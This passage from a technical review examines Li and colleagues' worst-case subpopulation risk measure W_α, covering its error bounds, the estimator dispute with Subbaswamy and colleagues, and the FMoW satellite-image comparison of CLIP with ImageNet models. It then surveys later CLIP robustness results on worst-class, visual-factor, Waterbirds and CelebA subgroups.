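The bounds are too loose to certify a model. In the bound based on prediction error, the proof gives the last term a factor of at least √2. With 10,000 images, two folds, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.05, that term alone is about 11 times B, the highest possible loss, and halving it takes 16 times as many images. The developer also can't observe Δ(μ̄), because the best regression in the family is unknown. Li and colleagues suggest replacing its error with the lowest error that any member of the family could achieve on the same fold. But for a network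 flexible enough to match every loss exactly, that minimum is zero, so the bound counts all the unpredictable variation between images as regression error.

The correction doesn't improve these bounds either. The 2021 paper by Li and colleagues multiplies the regression error by 1/α, and the revision multiplies it by 2/α because its proof bounds the plug-in estimate and the correction separately and adds the two bounds. The correction helps only in the central limit theorem.

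Cross-entropy has no maximum, so neither bound covers it. The revision includes a bound for some unbounded losses, but it assumes that the family of regressions contains the true conditional risk.

### A simulation with a known answer

Li and colleagues tested the method on artificial data for which they could compute the right answer. Each case had five independent, normally distributed features. A fixed linear rule determined the class, and they reversed the rule for the 5% of cases whose first feature was above 1.645. They evaluated a separate linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, using the hinge loss. This loss is zero when a prediction is right by a wide enough margin and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Z was the first feature and α was 0.3.

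To find the true value, they simulated 150,000 values of the first feature, with 100,000 cases for each, and obtained 0.647. They then ran the method 40 times at each of nine sample sizes, doubling from 1,000 to 256,000. For the regression they used XGBoost, one of the tree-based methods from the warfarin comparison. The estimates converged towards 0.647 as the samples grew.

This was an easy test because Z was a single number, which made the regression very simple. The share of 0.3 was also six times the size of the difficult group, so at least five sixths of the worst subpopulation came from outside that group. Li and colleagues describe the simulated estimator in the notation of the plug-in, without the correction, and don't report how often the confidence interval contains the true value. The simulation supports the basic idea of predicting the loss and averaging the tail, but it doesn't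 test the correction, or the small α and complicated Z for which a developer would most want the method.

### When the regression smooths away the extremes

In practice the regression tends to underestimate the highest risks, because it estimates the risk of a rare kind of image partly from more common images that resemble it. If a decision tree puts 10 images with an average loss of 6 in the same branch as 40 images with an average loss of 1, each of the 50 images gets a fitted risk of 2. Penalties against overfitting make such grouping more likely. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* warns that these penalties can smooth over rare regions with high loss, which makes the estimated worst case too low when the tail is small.

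Li and colleagues found signs of this in their satellite-image experiments, where they also describe averaging plug-in estimates. They plotted histograms of the actual losses and the fitted risks for two models, a CLIP model and DenseNet, a conventional network pre-trained on ImageNet. DenseNet had many more extreme losses, and the fitted risks missed them. Because the underestimation was worse for the ImageNet-trained models, which already had the higher estimated W_α, Li and colleagues argue that CLIP's true advantage is probably larger than estimated. They rightly call this fortuitous, since the comparison would have exaggerated the better model's advantage if the regression had flattened that model's losses more.

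The histograms can't show how serious the problem is, because conditional risks are averages and should be less extreme than individual losses even when the regression is perfect. If three images from one region and year have a loss of 0.1 and a fourth has a loss of 7.7, a fitted risk of 2 is correct for all four. A better check is to compare the flagged images' average fitted risk with their average actual loss on the held-out fold. The correction is the average loss minus the average fitted risk, and a large positive correction means that the regression is underestimating the tail. Developers who publish a W_α should also publish its correction.

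The correction can be near zero even when the regression misses a difficult subgroup. In the decision-tree example, the tree predicts a loss of 2 for each of the 50 images, which is exactly their average loss, so the correction is zero. But the tree can't distinguish the 10 difficult images from the other 40. Detecting them requires a regression that can separate the two groups and enough images of the rare kind to train it.

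Underestimation also affects the robustness threshold α*, the smallest share at which a model's worst-case loss is acceptable. Li and colleagues search for the α at which the plug-in estimate equals the maximum acceptable loss. The estimate can only fall as α rises, so they can find this value quickly by repeatedly halving the search interval. They don't apply the correction to this threshold, even in the revised paper. For model A, with a maximum loss of 3, the true threshold is 0.30, but the fitted risks in the table above give 0.21. A developer who wanted acceptable performance on every subpopulation of at least 25% would therefore pass model A when it should fail.

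Li and colleagues do prove an error bound for this estimate. With high probability, either α* is below a floor that the developer sets in advance, or the relative error is at most

$$\left|\frac{\alpha^*}{\hat\alpha}-1\right|\le\frac{U}{\text{average of }(\hat\mu(Z)-\hat q)_+}$$

where U/α bounds the error of the plug-in estimate at share α, and q̂ is the cutoff for the floor or for the estimated threshold, whichever is smaller. As the floor gets lower, fewer images exceed the cutoff, the denominator shrinks and the bound becomes useless. They suspect that no method can avoid this.

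### The dispute over a rival estimator

At about the same time as the 2021 paper, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria proposed a very similar estimator in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. When the user holds some variables' distributions fixed, the cutoff differs with the values of those variables. Otherwise the cutoff is a single number η̂, and in the notation used here the estimate from one fold is

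$$\hat\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_i\Big[(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\hat\eta)_+ +\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat\eta\}\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big)\Big]$$

The two methods differ only in how they set the cutoff η. Li and colleagues choose a new minimising value on the held-out fold, while Subbaswamy and colleagues reuse the cutoff from the other folds. Li and colleagues object that errors in the reused cutoff need a separate correction. They call the central limit theorem in Subbaswamy and colleagues' paper erroneous and say that the paper's estimator does not appear to be properly corrected.

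A small error in the cutoff has no first-order effect on the estimate, so no extra correction is necessary and the objection seems to be wrong on its main point. Suppose the cutoff η̂ is too high by a small amount d. The term η̂ rises by d. The average excess over the cutoff falls by d times α, the share of images above it, and dividing by α makes this a fall of d, which cancels the rise. The remaining term averages zero wherever the cutoff lies, provided the fitted risks are right. In the four-group example, cutoffs of 2 and 2.5 both give 3.75 with the true risks of model A.

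Subbaswamy and colleagues made this argument in their appendix before the criticism appeared. Their written proof has faults. As Li and colleagues point out, it cites Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of an optimum, for an expression that contains no optimisation. It also changes the meaning of α between the main text and the appendix. These are reasons to rewrite the proof, but they don't show that the estimator is biased. The choice between the two estimators matters little in practice. With the same fitted risks and the same cutoff, Li and colleagues' estimate is never the higher one, because they take a minimum over η, and the gap is small when the cutoff is nearly right.

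Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared their estimate with results from a real change of setting. They evaluated a model for diagnosing sepsis using data from 10,000 patients at one hospital, where doctors ordered a certain blood test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital, doctors ordered it for 23%. They found that the worst 39% of cases at the first hospital also had a 23% testing rate, holding the mix of patients and the frequency of sepsis fixed, and estimated the model's accuracy on those cases. The actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate and well inside its 95% confidence interval. However, this was a single comparison between two hospitals in the same network with similar patients, and a worst-case estimate only has to be no higher than the actual accuracy, so the close match may be partly luck.

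## The satellite-image comparison of CLIP with ImageNet-trained models

To find out whether a worst-case measure picked the right model, a developer needs data from after the choice. Li and colleagues used satellite images for this test. They estimated W_α for four classifiers on images from 2002 to 2013, then compared the estimates with the classifiers' results on images from 2016 to 2018. One classifier was a version of CLIP, and the other three were networks pretrained on ImageNet.

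### The images and the four candidates

The images come from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), which contains over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries. Researchers could use a good classifier to track deforestation, population change or poverty in remote regions at low cost. Li and colleagues used FMoW-WILDS, a smaller version designed to test models on new periods and places. The task is to assign each image to one of 62 land-use categories. The metadata include each image's longitude, latitude, region, year and cloud cover (from 1 to 10).

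| Set | Years | Images | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2013 | 76,863 | Fine-tuning |
| Validation | 2002–2013 | 11,483 | Estimating W_α |
| Earlier test | 2002–2013 | 11,327 | None |
| Middle period | 2013–2016 | 19,915 | None |
| Later test | 2016–2018 | 22,108 | Checking the choice |

The paper says the validation set has 11,483 images in the main text but 19,915 in the appendix. The appendix also gives 19,915 for the middle period, so its validation figure is probably a copying mistake. The worst 5% of 11,483 images is 574 images. If the set had 19,915, the worst 5% would be 996 images and a confidence interval would be about a quarter narrower.

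The four candidates were:

- DenseNet-121 ERM, a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way to minimise its average loss (ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation).
- DenseNet-121 IRM, the same network with an extra penalty in training if different domains would need different final classifiers (IRM stands for invariant risk minimisation).
- DPN-68, a network with another architecture.
- CLIP WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a zero-shot CLIP model with those of a version fine-tuned on FMoW. The underlying model is ViT-B/16, a transformer that reads an image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

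Li and colleagues wanted candidate models that a developer couldn't tell apart by the usual scores. The ImageNet-trained models classified about 60% of validation images correctly, so the researchers looked for a CLIP mixture with similar accuracy. The one they found was weighted 60% zero-shot and 40% fine-tuned.

CLIP still had a lower average loss, at 1.6 compared with between 2.4 and 2.8 for the other three models. To remove this advantage as well, they changed CLIP's temperature until its average loss was 2.78, the same as the worst of the other three. They hoped W_α would still show CLIP to be the robust model.

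### What each rule would have chosen

| Model | Accuracy 2002–2013 | Loss 2002–2013 | Accuracy 2016–2018 | Loss 2016–2018 | Africa accuracy 2016–2018 | Africa loss 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

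A developer who went by validation accuracy would have had a three-way tie. One who went by average loss would have chosen DenseNet IRM, which had the lowest accuracy of the four on the later images. With all the metadata as core attributes, the estimated W_α was much lower for CLIP than for the other three, and the gap grew as α got smaller. A developer who used W_α would therefore have chosen CLIP, which did best on every later measure in the table.

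CLIP's lead of 3 percentage points over its closest rivals is about 660 of the 22,108 later images. Each accuracy has a sampling error of only about 0.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of test images. The lead is larger in Africa, the region where all four models did worst.

The table doesn't give accuracy in Africa for 2002–2013, so we can't see how much of the problem was already visible. Li and colleagues do report that DenseNet ERM performed similarly across regions and across years on the earlier data, but quite differently across combinations of region and year. If that is right, a list of accuracies by region would have shown little of the problem. They don't test this by comparing W_α with each candidate's lowest regional accuracy on the validation images. That comparison would have been useful because the lowest regional accuracy is much easier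 to compute than W_α.

Li and colleagues also found that single-unit and multi-unit housing became much more common in the African images in the later period. Some of the drop in Africa may therefore come from this change in the mix of classes, and some from changes in how the same kinds of place look from above.

W_α guarantees nothing about these later images. Each subpopulation in its definition is a reweighting of the validation data, which ends in 2013 and so contains no images from 2016. If the year is one of the core attributes, no value of α is small enough to include them. The experiment tests the looser idea that a model which performs evenly across subpopulations of old data will also perform better on new data. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from many models and datasets.

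The published curves may not include the correction for the regression's errors. The main text refers to the full procedure, but the appendix describes a two-fold version with XGBoost and mentions no correction. The curves are averages over 50 random seeds, and their error bars show the variation between seeds. All 50 runs drew on the same validation images, so the error bars understate the uncertainty from having only one validation set.

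### Two more pairs at matched accuracy

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two weaker ImageNet-trained networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11. They made a new CLIP mixture to match the accuracy of each, with 24% and 27% fine-tuned weight. The average losses match almost exactly too. For these four models the paper prints the worst-case loss at α = 0.10:

| Model | Accuracy 2002–2013 | Loss 2002–2013 | W₀.₁₀ | Accuracy 2016–2018 | Loss 2016–2018 |
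|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 24% fine-tuned | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% | 3.36 |
| CLIP, 27% fine-tuned | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% | 3.68 |

Within each pair, the model with the lower W₀.₁₀ was more accurate later. ResNet-18 started one point ahead of its CLIP partner and finished five points behind. Their W₀.₁₀ values also differ widely. ResNet-18's loss on its worst tenth is 1.8 times its average loss, compared with only 1.2 times for its CLIP partner.

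W₀.₁₀ is less reliable for comparing models from different pairs. ResNet-18 has a lower W₀.₁₀ than VGG-11, but VGG-11 was five points more accurate on the later images. Likewise, the CLIP mixture with 24% fine-tuned weight has a slightly lower W₀.₁₀ than the one with 27%, but it was three points less accurate. However, the validation accuracies of the models in each comparison differ by three or four points, so a developer could have used validation accuracy to choose correctly.

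Ranking the four models by their loss on the later images instead gives the same order as ranking them by W₀.₁₀. So in this table W₀.₁₀ is a good guide to future loss but a mixed guide to future accuracy. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know how many images a classifier will get right.

### Changing the attributes

The choice of Z decides which subpopulations count, and Li and colleagues tried six versions:

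| Core attributes Z | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|
| All metadata (longitude, latitude, region, year, cloud cover) | CLIP has a much lower worst-case loss, especially at small α |
| All metadata and the class label | Worst-case losses are much higher for all models |
| Region and year | Less pessimistic than with all metadata |
| Region, year and the class label | Much higher again, with CLIP well ahead |
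| All metadata and the class name encoded as text | No significant change from using the label, and the same ranking |
| All metadata, the class label and the encoded name | No significant change, and the same ranking |

As expected, dropping attributes from Z made the estimates less pessimistic. The class label matters a lot because DenseNet ERM's error rate varies widely between land-use categories. If Z contains only places and dates, each conditional risk is an average over all the classes found there, which hides the hard ones. With the label in Z, the worst subpopulation can include images from the hard classes and exclude those from the easy ones.

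Adding the label to Z also makes the measure cover changes in the mix of classes, such as the growth of housing in the African images. A low W_α then means that the model would do well even if that mix changed. But this version is also much stricter. If the classes were equally common, the worst 10% of images could consist of just the six hardest classes from around the world.

Including the label also makes estimation harder. Five regions and about twelve years give 60 combinations, with about 190 validation images each. Adding the 62 classes raises this to 3,720 combinations with about three images each, and only half of those images are available for fitting the regression. For most combinations, the regression therefore has to estimate the risk from images in similar combinations.

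Li and colleagues replaced each category number with an encoding of the class name. They put the name into 17 prompts, such as "satellite photo of a CLASSNAME in africa.", and ran the prompts through CLIP's text encoder. Similar classes should get similar vectors, so data on single-unit housing could help a regression predict the loss on multi-unit housing.

It isn't surprising that the estimates hardly changed, because the vector depends only on the class. As long as no two classes share a vector, it carries the same information as the label, so the subpopulations and the true W_α stay the same. The experiment shows that the regression gives similar answers with either form of the class, which is reassuring, but it doesn't test robustness to a new kind of subpopulation. That would require text describing something about the individual image that the other attributes leave out.

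### Confidence and recognition

Li and colleagues calculated W_α from cross-entropy loss, which depends on a classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy. This makes the comparison difficult to interpret, because a classifier that spreads its probability evenly never has a very high loss. For example, a classifier that gives each of the 62 classes a probability of 1/62 gets only one image in 62 right. Its loss on every image is ln 62, or about 4.13, so its average loss and its W_α at every α are also 4.13.

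Several of the published figures are worse than the loss of 4.13 from random guessing. ResNet-18 has a W₀.₁₀ of 5.05 and VGG-11 has one of 6.07. All three ImageNet-trained models in the main comparison also exceed 4.13 on the later African images. By these numbers alone, random guessing would be better than a classifier that is right on about a third of African images.

This suggests that part of CLIP's advantage is calibration. Li and colleagues note that DenseNet ERM is overconfident when it is wrong, but they don't discuss what their temperature change did to CLIP's worst-case loss. The argument that follows is therefore this report's inference from their published figures.

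The paper doesn't report whether CLIP's temperature was raised or lowered. As the temperature rises from near zero, the average loss falls to a minimum and then climbs towards 4.13, so CLIP's average loss can be 2.78 at two temperatures. Its predictions would be overconfident at the lower temperature and have very low confidence at the higher one.

The results point to the high temperature as the cause. Suppose CLIP has one typical loss on the images it gets right and another on the images it gets wrong. Losses of 2.27 and 3.58 then reproduce all three of its published averages (2.78, 2.84 and 3.08) to within 0.01. These losses correspond to a probability for the true class of about 10% when CLIP is right and 3% when it is wrong. CLIP is therefore extremely underconfident, since its accuracy is 61%.

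DenseNet ERM, by contrast, must have an average loss of at least 6.0 on its wrong answers in Africa. Its top choice among the 62 classes always has a probability of at least 1/62, so its right answers have a loss of at most 4.13. Its accuracy in Africa is only 33%, and its average loss over all answers there is 5.41.

Now imagine that CLIP and DenseNet ERM made exactly the same mistakes, and that both were wrong on 90% of the images in the worst tenth of the data. With the typical losses above, W₀.₁₀ would be about 3.45 for CLIP:

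$$0.1\times 2.27+0.9\times 3.58\approx 3.45$$

If DenseNet ERM had zero loss on the validation images it classified correctly, its average loss on the rest would be 2.78/0.39, or about 7.1, and its W₀.₁₀ would be about 6.4. The measure would strongly favour CLIP, even though both models classified the same images correctly.

At the low temperature, CLIP would have had the same accuracy and the same average loss of 2.78, but its wrong answers could have had an average loss of up to 7.1, like those of DenseNet ERM. Much of its advantage in W_α could then have disappeared. Li and colleagues meant the temperature change as a handicap, and it was one for the average loss. But raising the temperature also makes the losses more equal across images, which lowers W_α at a given average loss.

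Another problem is that, at the original temperature, a developer who compared only average losses would have chosen CLIP without calculating the worst case. CLIP's average loss was 1.6, and the lowest among its rivals was 2.44.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap in Africa is due to confidence. Let both classifiers keep their top choices, but give each top choice a probability of 61% and divide the other 39% evenly among the remaining 61 classes. A right answer then has a loss of 0.49 and a wrong one has a loss of 5.05. With the published accuracies in Africa, the losses would be:

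- CLIP: 0.38 × 0.49 + 0.62 × 5.05 = 3.32
- DenseNet ERM: 0.33 × 0.49 + 0.67 × 5.05 = 3.55

The gap is 0.23, about a tenth of the published gap of 2.33. This calculation uses only the top choice, so the true share could be somewhat different, but most of the difference in loss seems to be a difference in confidence.

However, calibration can't explain why CLIP was more accurate on the later images, because temperature doesn't affect accuracy. Selecting by W_α gave the better model, but we can't tell from these results whether that was because CLIP recognised more images in the difficult subpopulations of the old data or because it was less confident.

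VGG-11 had a worse tail than ResNet-18, but its later accuracy was higher and had fallen by six points, compared with eight for ResNet-18. This pair is a counterexample to the idea that overconfidence is a warning sign. The idea may still be true in general, because a model that is very sure of its mistakes on old data may have learned patterns that won't last.

Computing W_α from error rates is the obvious way to settle the matter. Li and colleagues leave this to future work because they expect a loss that is always 0 or 1 to make the conditional risks harder to estimate. It still seems worth trying, because an error rate doesn't depend on temperature and can't exceed 1, so it also satisfies the bounded-loss assumption behind their finite-sample bounds. Another option, which also requires no retraining, is to tune each candidate's temperature on a separate set of images before comparing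 worst-case cross-entropy.

### What kind of choice the experiment tested

All the CLIP models in the experiment mix the same two sets of weights, one zero-shot and one fine-tuned. Li and colleagues didn't compare two CLIP-style models from separate training runs, which is the choice a developer of such models would usually face. CLIP also differs from DenseNet by an unusual amount, in architecture, in the amount and kind of training data, and in the use of weight averaging. A measure that can tell these two apart may fail to distinguish two CLIP-style models with the same design and slightly different training data.

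Researchers also knew beforehand which model was better. Wortsman and colleagues had reported that CLIP models improved on earlier results on FMoW, and Li and colleagues cite this as a reason for including one. The experiment shows that W_α agrees with what researchers already believed about CLIP. A stronger test would compute W_α for many candidates whose later performance nobody had seen, then count how often it beat a simpler rule.

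### Later results on the same images

Researchers have continued to use FMoW to test CLIP models, usually by their accuracy in the worst world region. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives results for several versions of the same model that Li and colleagues used, CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Version of CLIP ViT-B/16 | Accuracy, familiar period | Worst-region accuracy, later period |
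|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 20.4% | 18.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.6% | 40.2% |
| WiSE-FT, 50% fine-tuned weight | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| WiSE-FT, 90% fine-tuned weight | 69.2% | 42.1% |
| CaRot | 51.9% | 26.8% |
| StarFT | 68.4% | 41.0% |
| L₂ penalty | 69.2% | 42.8% |
| SAE-FT | 69.2% | 42.8% |

The last four methods fine-tune a model without losing too much of what it learned before. CaRot trains the model to agree with a running average of its own earlier weights. StarFT uses text prompts that mention misleading features, and keeps the model's response to them close to that of the zero-shot model. The L₂ penalty discourages large changes in the image vectors. SAE-FT, the method the paper proposes, first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image vector down into a small number of active features. During fine-tuning, it then penalises the model for activating features that the zero-shot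 model didn't use for the same image.

The zero-shot model is poor at this task, so most of the accuracy of Li and colleagues' CLIP candidates came from fine-tuning. The equal mixture in the table is close to their main candidate, which had 40% fine-tuned weight. The mixture is seven points less accurate than the ordinary fine-tuned model on familiar images and almost exactly as accurate in the worst region. A developer with both models would have had no reason to choose the mixture. Li and colleagues needed it only to match DenseNet's accuracy.

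The same two rows show why a smaller drop in accuracy can be a misleading sign of robustness. The mixture loses 21 points between the two columns and the fine-tuned model loses 28, but both are equally accurate in the worst region.

The best versions perform similarly. SAE-FT's worst-region accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three training runs, so its 0.7-point lead over the 90% mixture is small. The much simpler L₂ penalty does as well as SAE-FT. The paper takes five of its fine-tuning results, including those for ordinary fine-tuning, CaRot and StarFT, from an earlier publication, which is another reason not to read much into one-point differences. By comparison, the five-point gap in Africa between CLIP and DenseNet ERM looks substantial.

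*Dual Risk Minimization* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) builds a worst-case goal into fine-tuning. Ideally, training would minimise the average loss while keeping the loss in the worst possible domain below a limit. Nobody can measure the loss in every possible domain, so the method uses a substitute. GPT-4 writes a short description of what each class looks like, without its surroundings, and CLIP compares every training image with these descriptions to produce a second set of labels. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the ordinary labels and the new ones. The idea is that a model should do better in unfamiliar domains if it relies on the object rather than the background. On FMoW, the method raised the out-of-distribution score of a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336, from 50.7% to 53.1%.

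Gains on one CLIP model may not carry over to another. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adapts the system to a new domain using a few images from that domain. Its worst-case accuracy on FMoW was 3.1 points higher than that of VDPG, an earlier method, with ViT-B/16, but only 0.3 points higher with the larger ViT-L/14.

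Other recent papers use FMoW without focusing on the worst region. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a separate classifier for each source domain and weight the classifiers using unlabelled images from the new domain. They report gains in overall accuracy and in accuracy averaged over groups, but the group average can rise without any improvement in the worst group. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) is more relevant to choosing between CLIP models because it fine-tunes four of them (ViT-L/14, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50) on FMoW under a single protocol, but it compares them by overall accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images.

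## Subgroups defined by class, visual factor and misleading background

Satellite images come with a date and a location, so Li and colleagues could build subgroups from metadata. Most photographs that people give to a CLIP-style model lack this metadata, but a developer can still form subgroups from what the images show, such as the object's class, its pose or size, or the combination of a class and a background. Researchers mostly compare these groups by accuracy rather than cross-entropy loss.

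### Classes that a model almost never recognises

The simplest way to divide a labelled test set is by class. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*. With bare class names as prompts, the model classified 64.1% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, but it got every image wrong in ten of the 1,000 classes. Each class has 50 validation images, so getting all 500 images in these ten classes right would have raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

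Shao and colleagues measure such failures by the average accuracy of the k worst classes. This is a special case of W_α, with the class as Z and error rates as the conditional risks. If the classes are equally common, W_α at α = k/1000 is the average error rate of the k worst classes. ViT-B/16 averaged 14.7% accuracy on its worst 100 classes, so its W₀.₁₀ was 85.3%. Every class has enough images to estimate its error rate directly, without fitting a regression. Chance still makes the worst scores look a little worse than they are, since a class with a true accuracy of 5% has about an 8% chance of scoring zero on 50 images.

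The wording of the prompts affects these scores:

| Prompts | ViT-B/16, worst 10 classes | ViT-B/16, worst 100 | ViT-B/16, all | ViT-L/14, worst 10 | ViT-L/14, worst 100 | ViT-L/14, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 0.0% | 14.7% | 64.1% | 0.6% | 21.3% | 71.6% |
| "A photo of a …" | 3.2% | 20.9% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 26.4% | 73.5% |
| Average of many prompts | 1.2% | 21.3% | 68.2% | 3.2% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
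| CPE | 5.2% | 24.0% | 67.7% | 5.2% | 30.3% | 75.0% |

The larger model, ViT-L/14, is about seven points more accurate overall, but it classifies almost no images correctly in its ten worst classes. Averaging many prompts instead of using one raised both models' overall accuracy. On the ten worst classes, accuracy rose slightly for ViT-L/14 and fell for ViT-B/16. We shouldn't read much into these ten-class changes, since two percentage points on 500 images is only ten images. On the worst 100 classes, where the estimates are steadier, averaging prompts improved accuracy for both models.

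Some classes fail because of their names. *From What to How* (2025) reports over 220 failures of CLIP models on ImageNet, whose causes include ambiguous words such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and misleading visual cues. The CLIP models handled misleading cues better than linear classifiers, but were much worse with ambiguous names and writing. When two classes have exactly the same name, they have the same text vector and no image encoder can tell them apart, so the developer needs to change the names rather than the checkpoint.

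The last row of the table, CPE, is the remedy that Shao and colleagues propose. It starts by measuring how easily the model confuses each class i with another:

$$\text{margin}_i=\bar s_{ii}-\max_{j\ne i}\bar s_{ij}$$

where s̄ᵢⱼ is the average similarity between images of class i and the prompt for class j. CPE asks GPT-3 to describe the 10% of classes with the lowest margins, and adds those descriptions to the prompts. It also gives more weight to prompt templates with better margins. It needs no labelled images because it uses the model's own predictions as labels.

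The drawback of that convenience is that if a model never recognises a class, every image it assigns to that class belongs to another one, so the margin is based entirely on the wrong images. CPE still raised accuracy on the ten worst classes to 5.2% for both models, but they remain useless for those classes because they miss about 95% of the images. Overall accuracy fell by about half a point compared with the plain average of prompts.

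### Pose, texture, size and other visual factors

Accuracy by class shows which objects a model misses, but not which views of them cause the errors. ImageNet-X labels ImageNet's validation images with visual factors such as pose, lighting and background. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) used ten of these factors to compare 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 models trained without captions.

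Models with higher overall accuracy tend to do better on every factor, so raw scores would mostly repeat the overall ranking. Tu and colleagues therefore plotted each model's accuracy on images with a given factor against its overall accuracy, and checked which kinds of model lay above or below the trend. Zero-shot CLIP models did better than their overall accuracy would predict on six factors: subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and objects that appear smaller or larger. They did worse than predicted on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about as well as other models on background.

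The source of the training data changes this profile. CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of image-caption pairs from the web, were more robust to shape, while those trained on OpenAI's own collection were more robust to pose and background. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend, so the profile seems to depend more on the source of the pairs than on their number.

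Filtering the data usually helps, but not on every factor. In one pair of ViT-B/16 models, filtering raised average accuracy over seven ImageNet test sets from 43% to 53%. Accuracy on objects that appear larger rose from 45% to 61%, but accuracy on images with unusual colours fell from 58% to 56%, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet handled patterns and partial views better than zero-shot models, but did worse on texture and larger objects. Tu and colleagues also tested CLIP models on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. They measured shape bias, the share of correct answers that follow the shape. Standard fine-tuning lowered it from 0.47 to 0.35 for ViT-B/16, while fine-tuning with the same kind of image-text loss used to train CLIP originally lowered it only to 0.45.

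Fine-tuning ViT-B/32 at a higher image resolution raised its ImageNet accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered its shape bias from 0.45 to 0.33. Two fine-tuned checkpoints with similar accuracy may therefore rely on quite different features.

Tu and colleagues' calibration results support the earlier warning about comparing models by cross-entropy. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy. A ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M had a higher calibration error than one trained on MetaCLIP's filtered data (0.13 against 0.09), but a lower error after each model's temperature was tuned (0.05 against 0.08).

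Images with unusual poses in ImageNet-X may also contain harder objects, so a low score on them needn't be due to pose. All comparisons between existing photographs have this kind of limitation. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to separate such causes by editing images. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds. They then changed the scale, viewpoint, orientation and other properties to produce COVAR, a dataset of 396,000 images.

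New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 24 points, but the drop ranged from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. The editing may have caused some of this, since an editing model can distort the object as well as replace its background.

Agarwal and colleagues evaluated 18 CLIP-style models. Two of them, both trained on DataComp-1B, illustrate how a near-tie can hide differences between factors:

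| Change to the image | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| New background only | 55.8% | 55.7% |
| Also cropped | 59.4% | 56.5% |
| Also flipped vertically | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| Also shown at another scale | 24.2% | 27.2% |
| Also shown from another viewpoint | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| Average of all eight versions | 44.5% | 44.7% |

A developer who expects upside-down objects should prefer ViT-B/16, and one who expects close crops should prefer ViT-B/32. Newer models do better overall but have similar weak points. A SigLIP 2 model with an input size of 512 pixels scored 64.9% with new backgrounds and 30.5% with new viewpoints. The best model on average, a ViT-H trained on 5 billion filtered pairs, scored 65.2% and 36.7% on the same two tests. Viewpoint gave the lowest accuracy for 12 of the 18 models, although Agarwal and colleagues call scale the hardest change.

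### Birds on the wrong background, and blond men

Waterbirds defines its subgroups by class and a misleading cue, the background. Its images show birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. For example, there are 1,057 waterbirds on water but only 56 on land. A model trained on these images can classify most of them correctly from the background alone.

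Zero-shot CLIP doesn't train on Waterbirds, but it may have learned a similar association from web photographs. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the accuracy of an OpenAI CLIP model on each of the four groups:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Landbirds and waterbirds are both harder to recognise on the wrong background, and the worst group is waterbirds on land. The model recognises 87.4% of waterbirds when 95% of them are on water, but only 79.2% when half are on land.

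CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has the same structure. The task is to decide whether a person is blond, and the dataset's male and female labels split each class in two, giving blond women, blond men, women with other hair colours, and men with other hair colours. Blond men are by far the rarest group, with 1,387 training images compared with 22,880 for blond women. A model trained on these images can learn to treat looking female as evidence of blond hair, and then misclassify blond men.

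Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, compared average and worst-group accuracy on nine benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Two of the nine are text tasks, on which they tested the language model GPT-Neo instead of CLIP. For four of the image benchmarks they report detailed zero-shot results for two CLIP models, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14:

| Benchmark | What separates the groups within a class | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst group |
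|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 92.2% | 36.6% | 87.3% | 25.7% |
| CelebA | Gender label | 81.9% | 74.0% | 71.9% | 62.1% |
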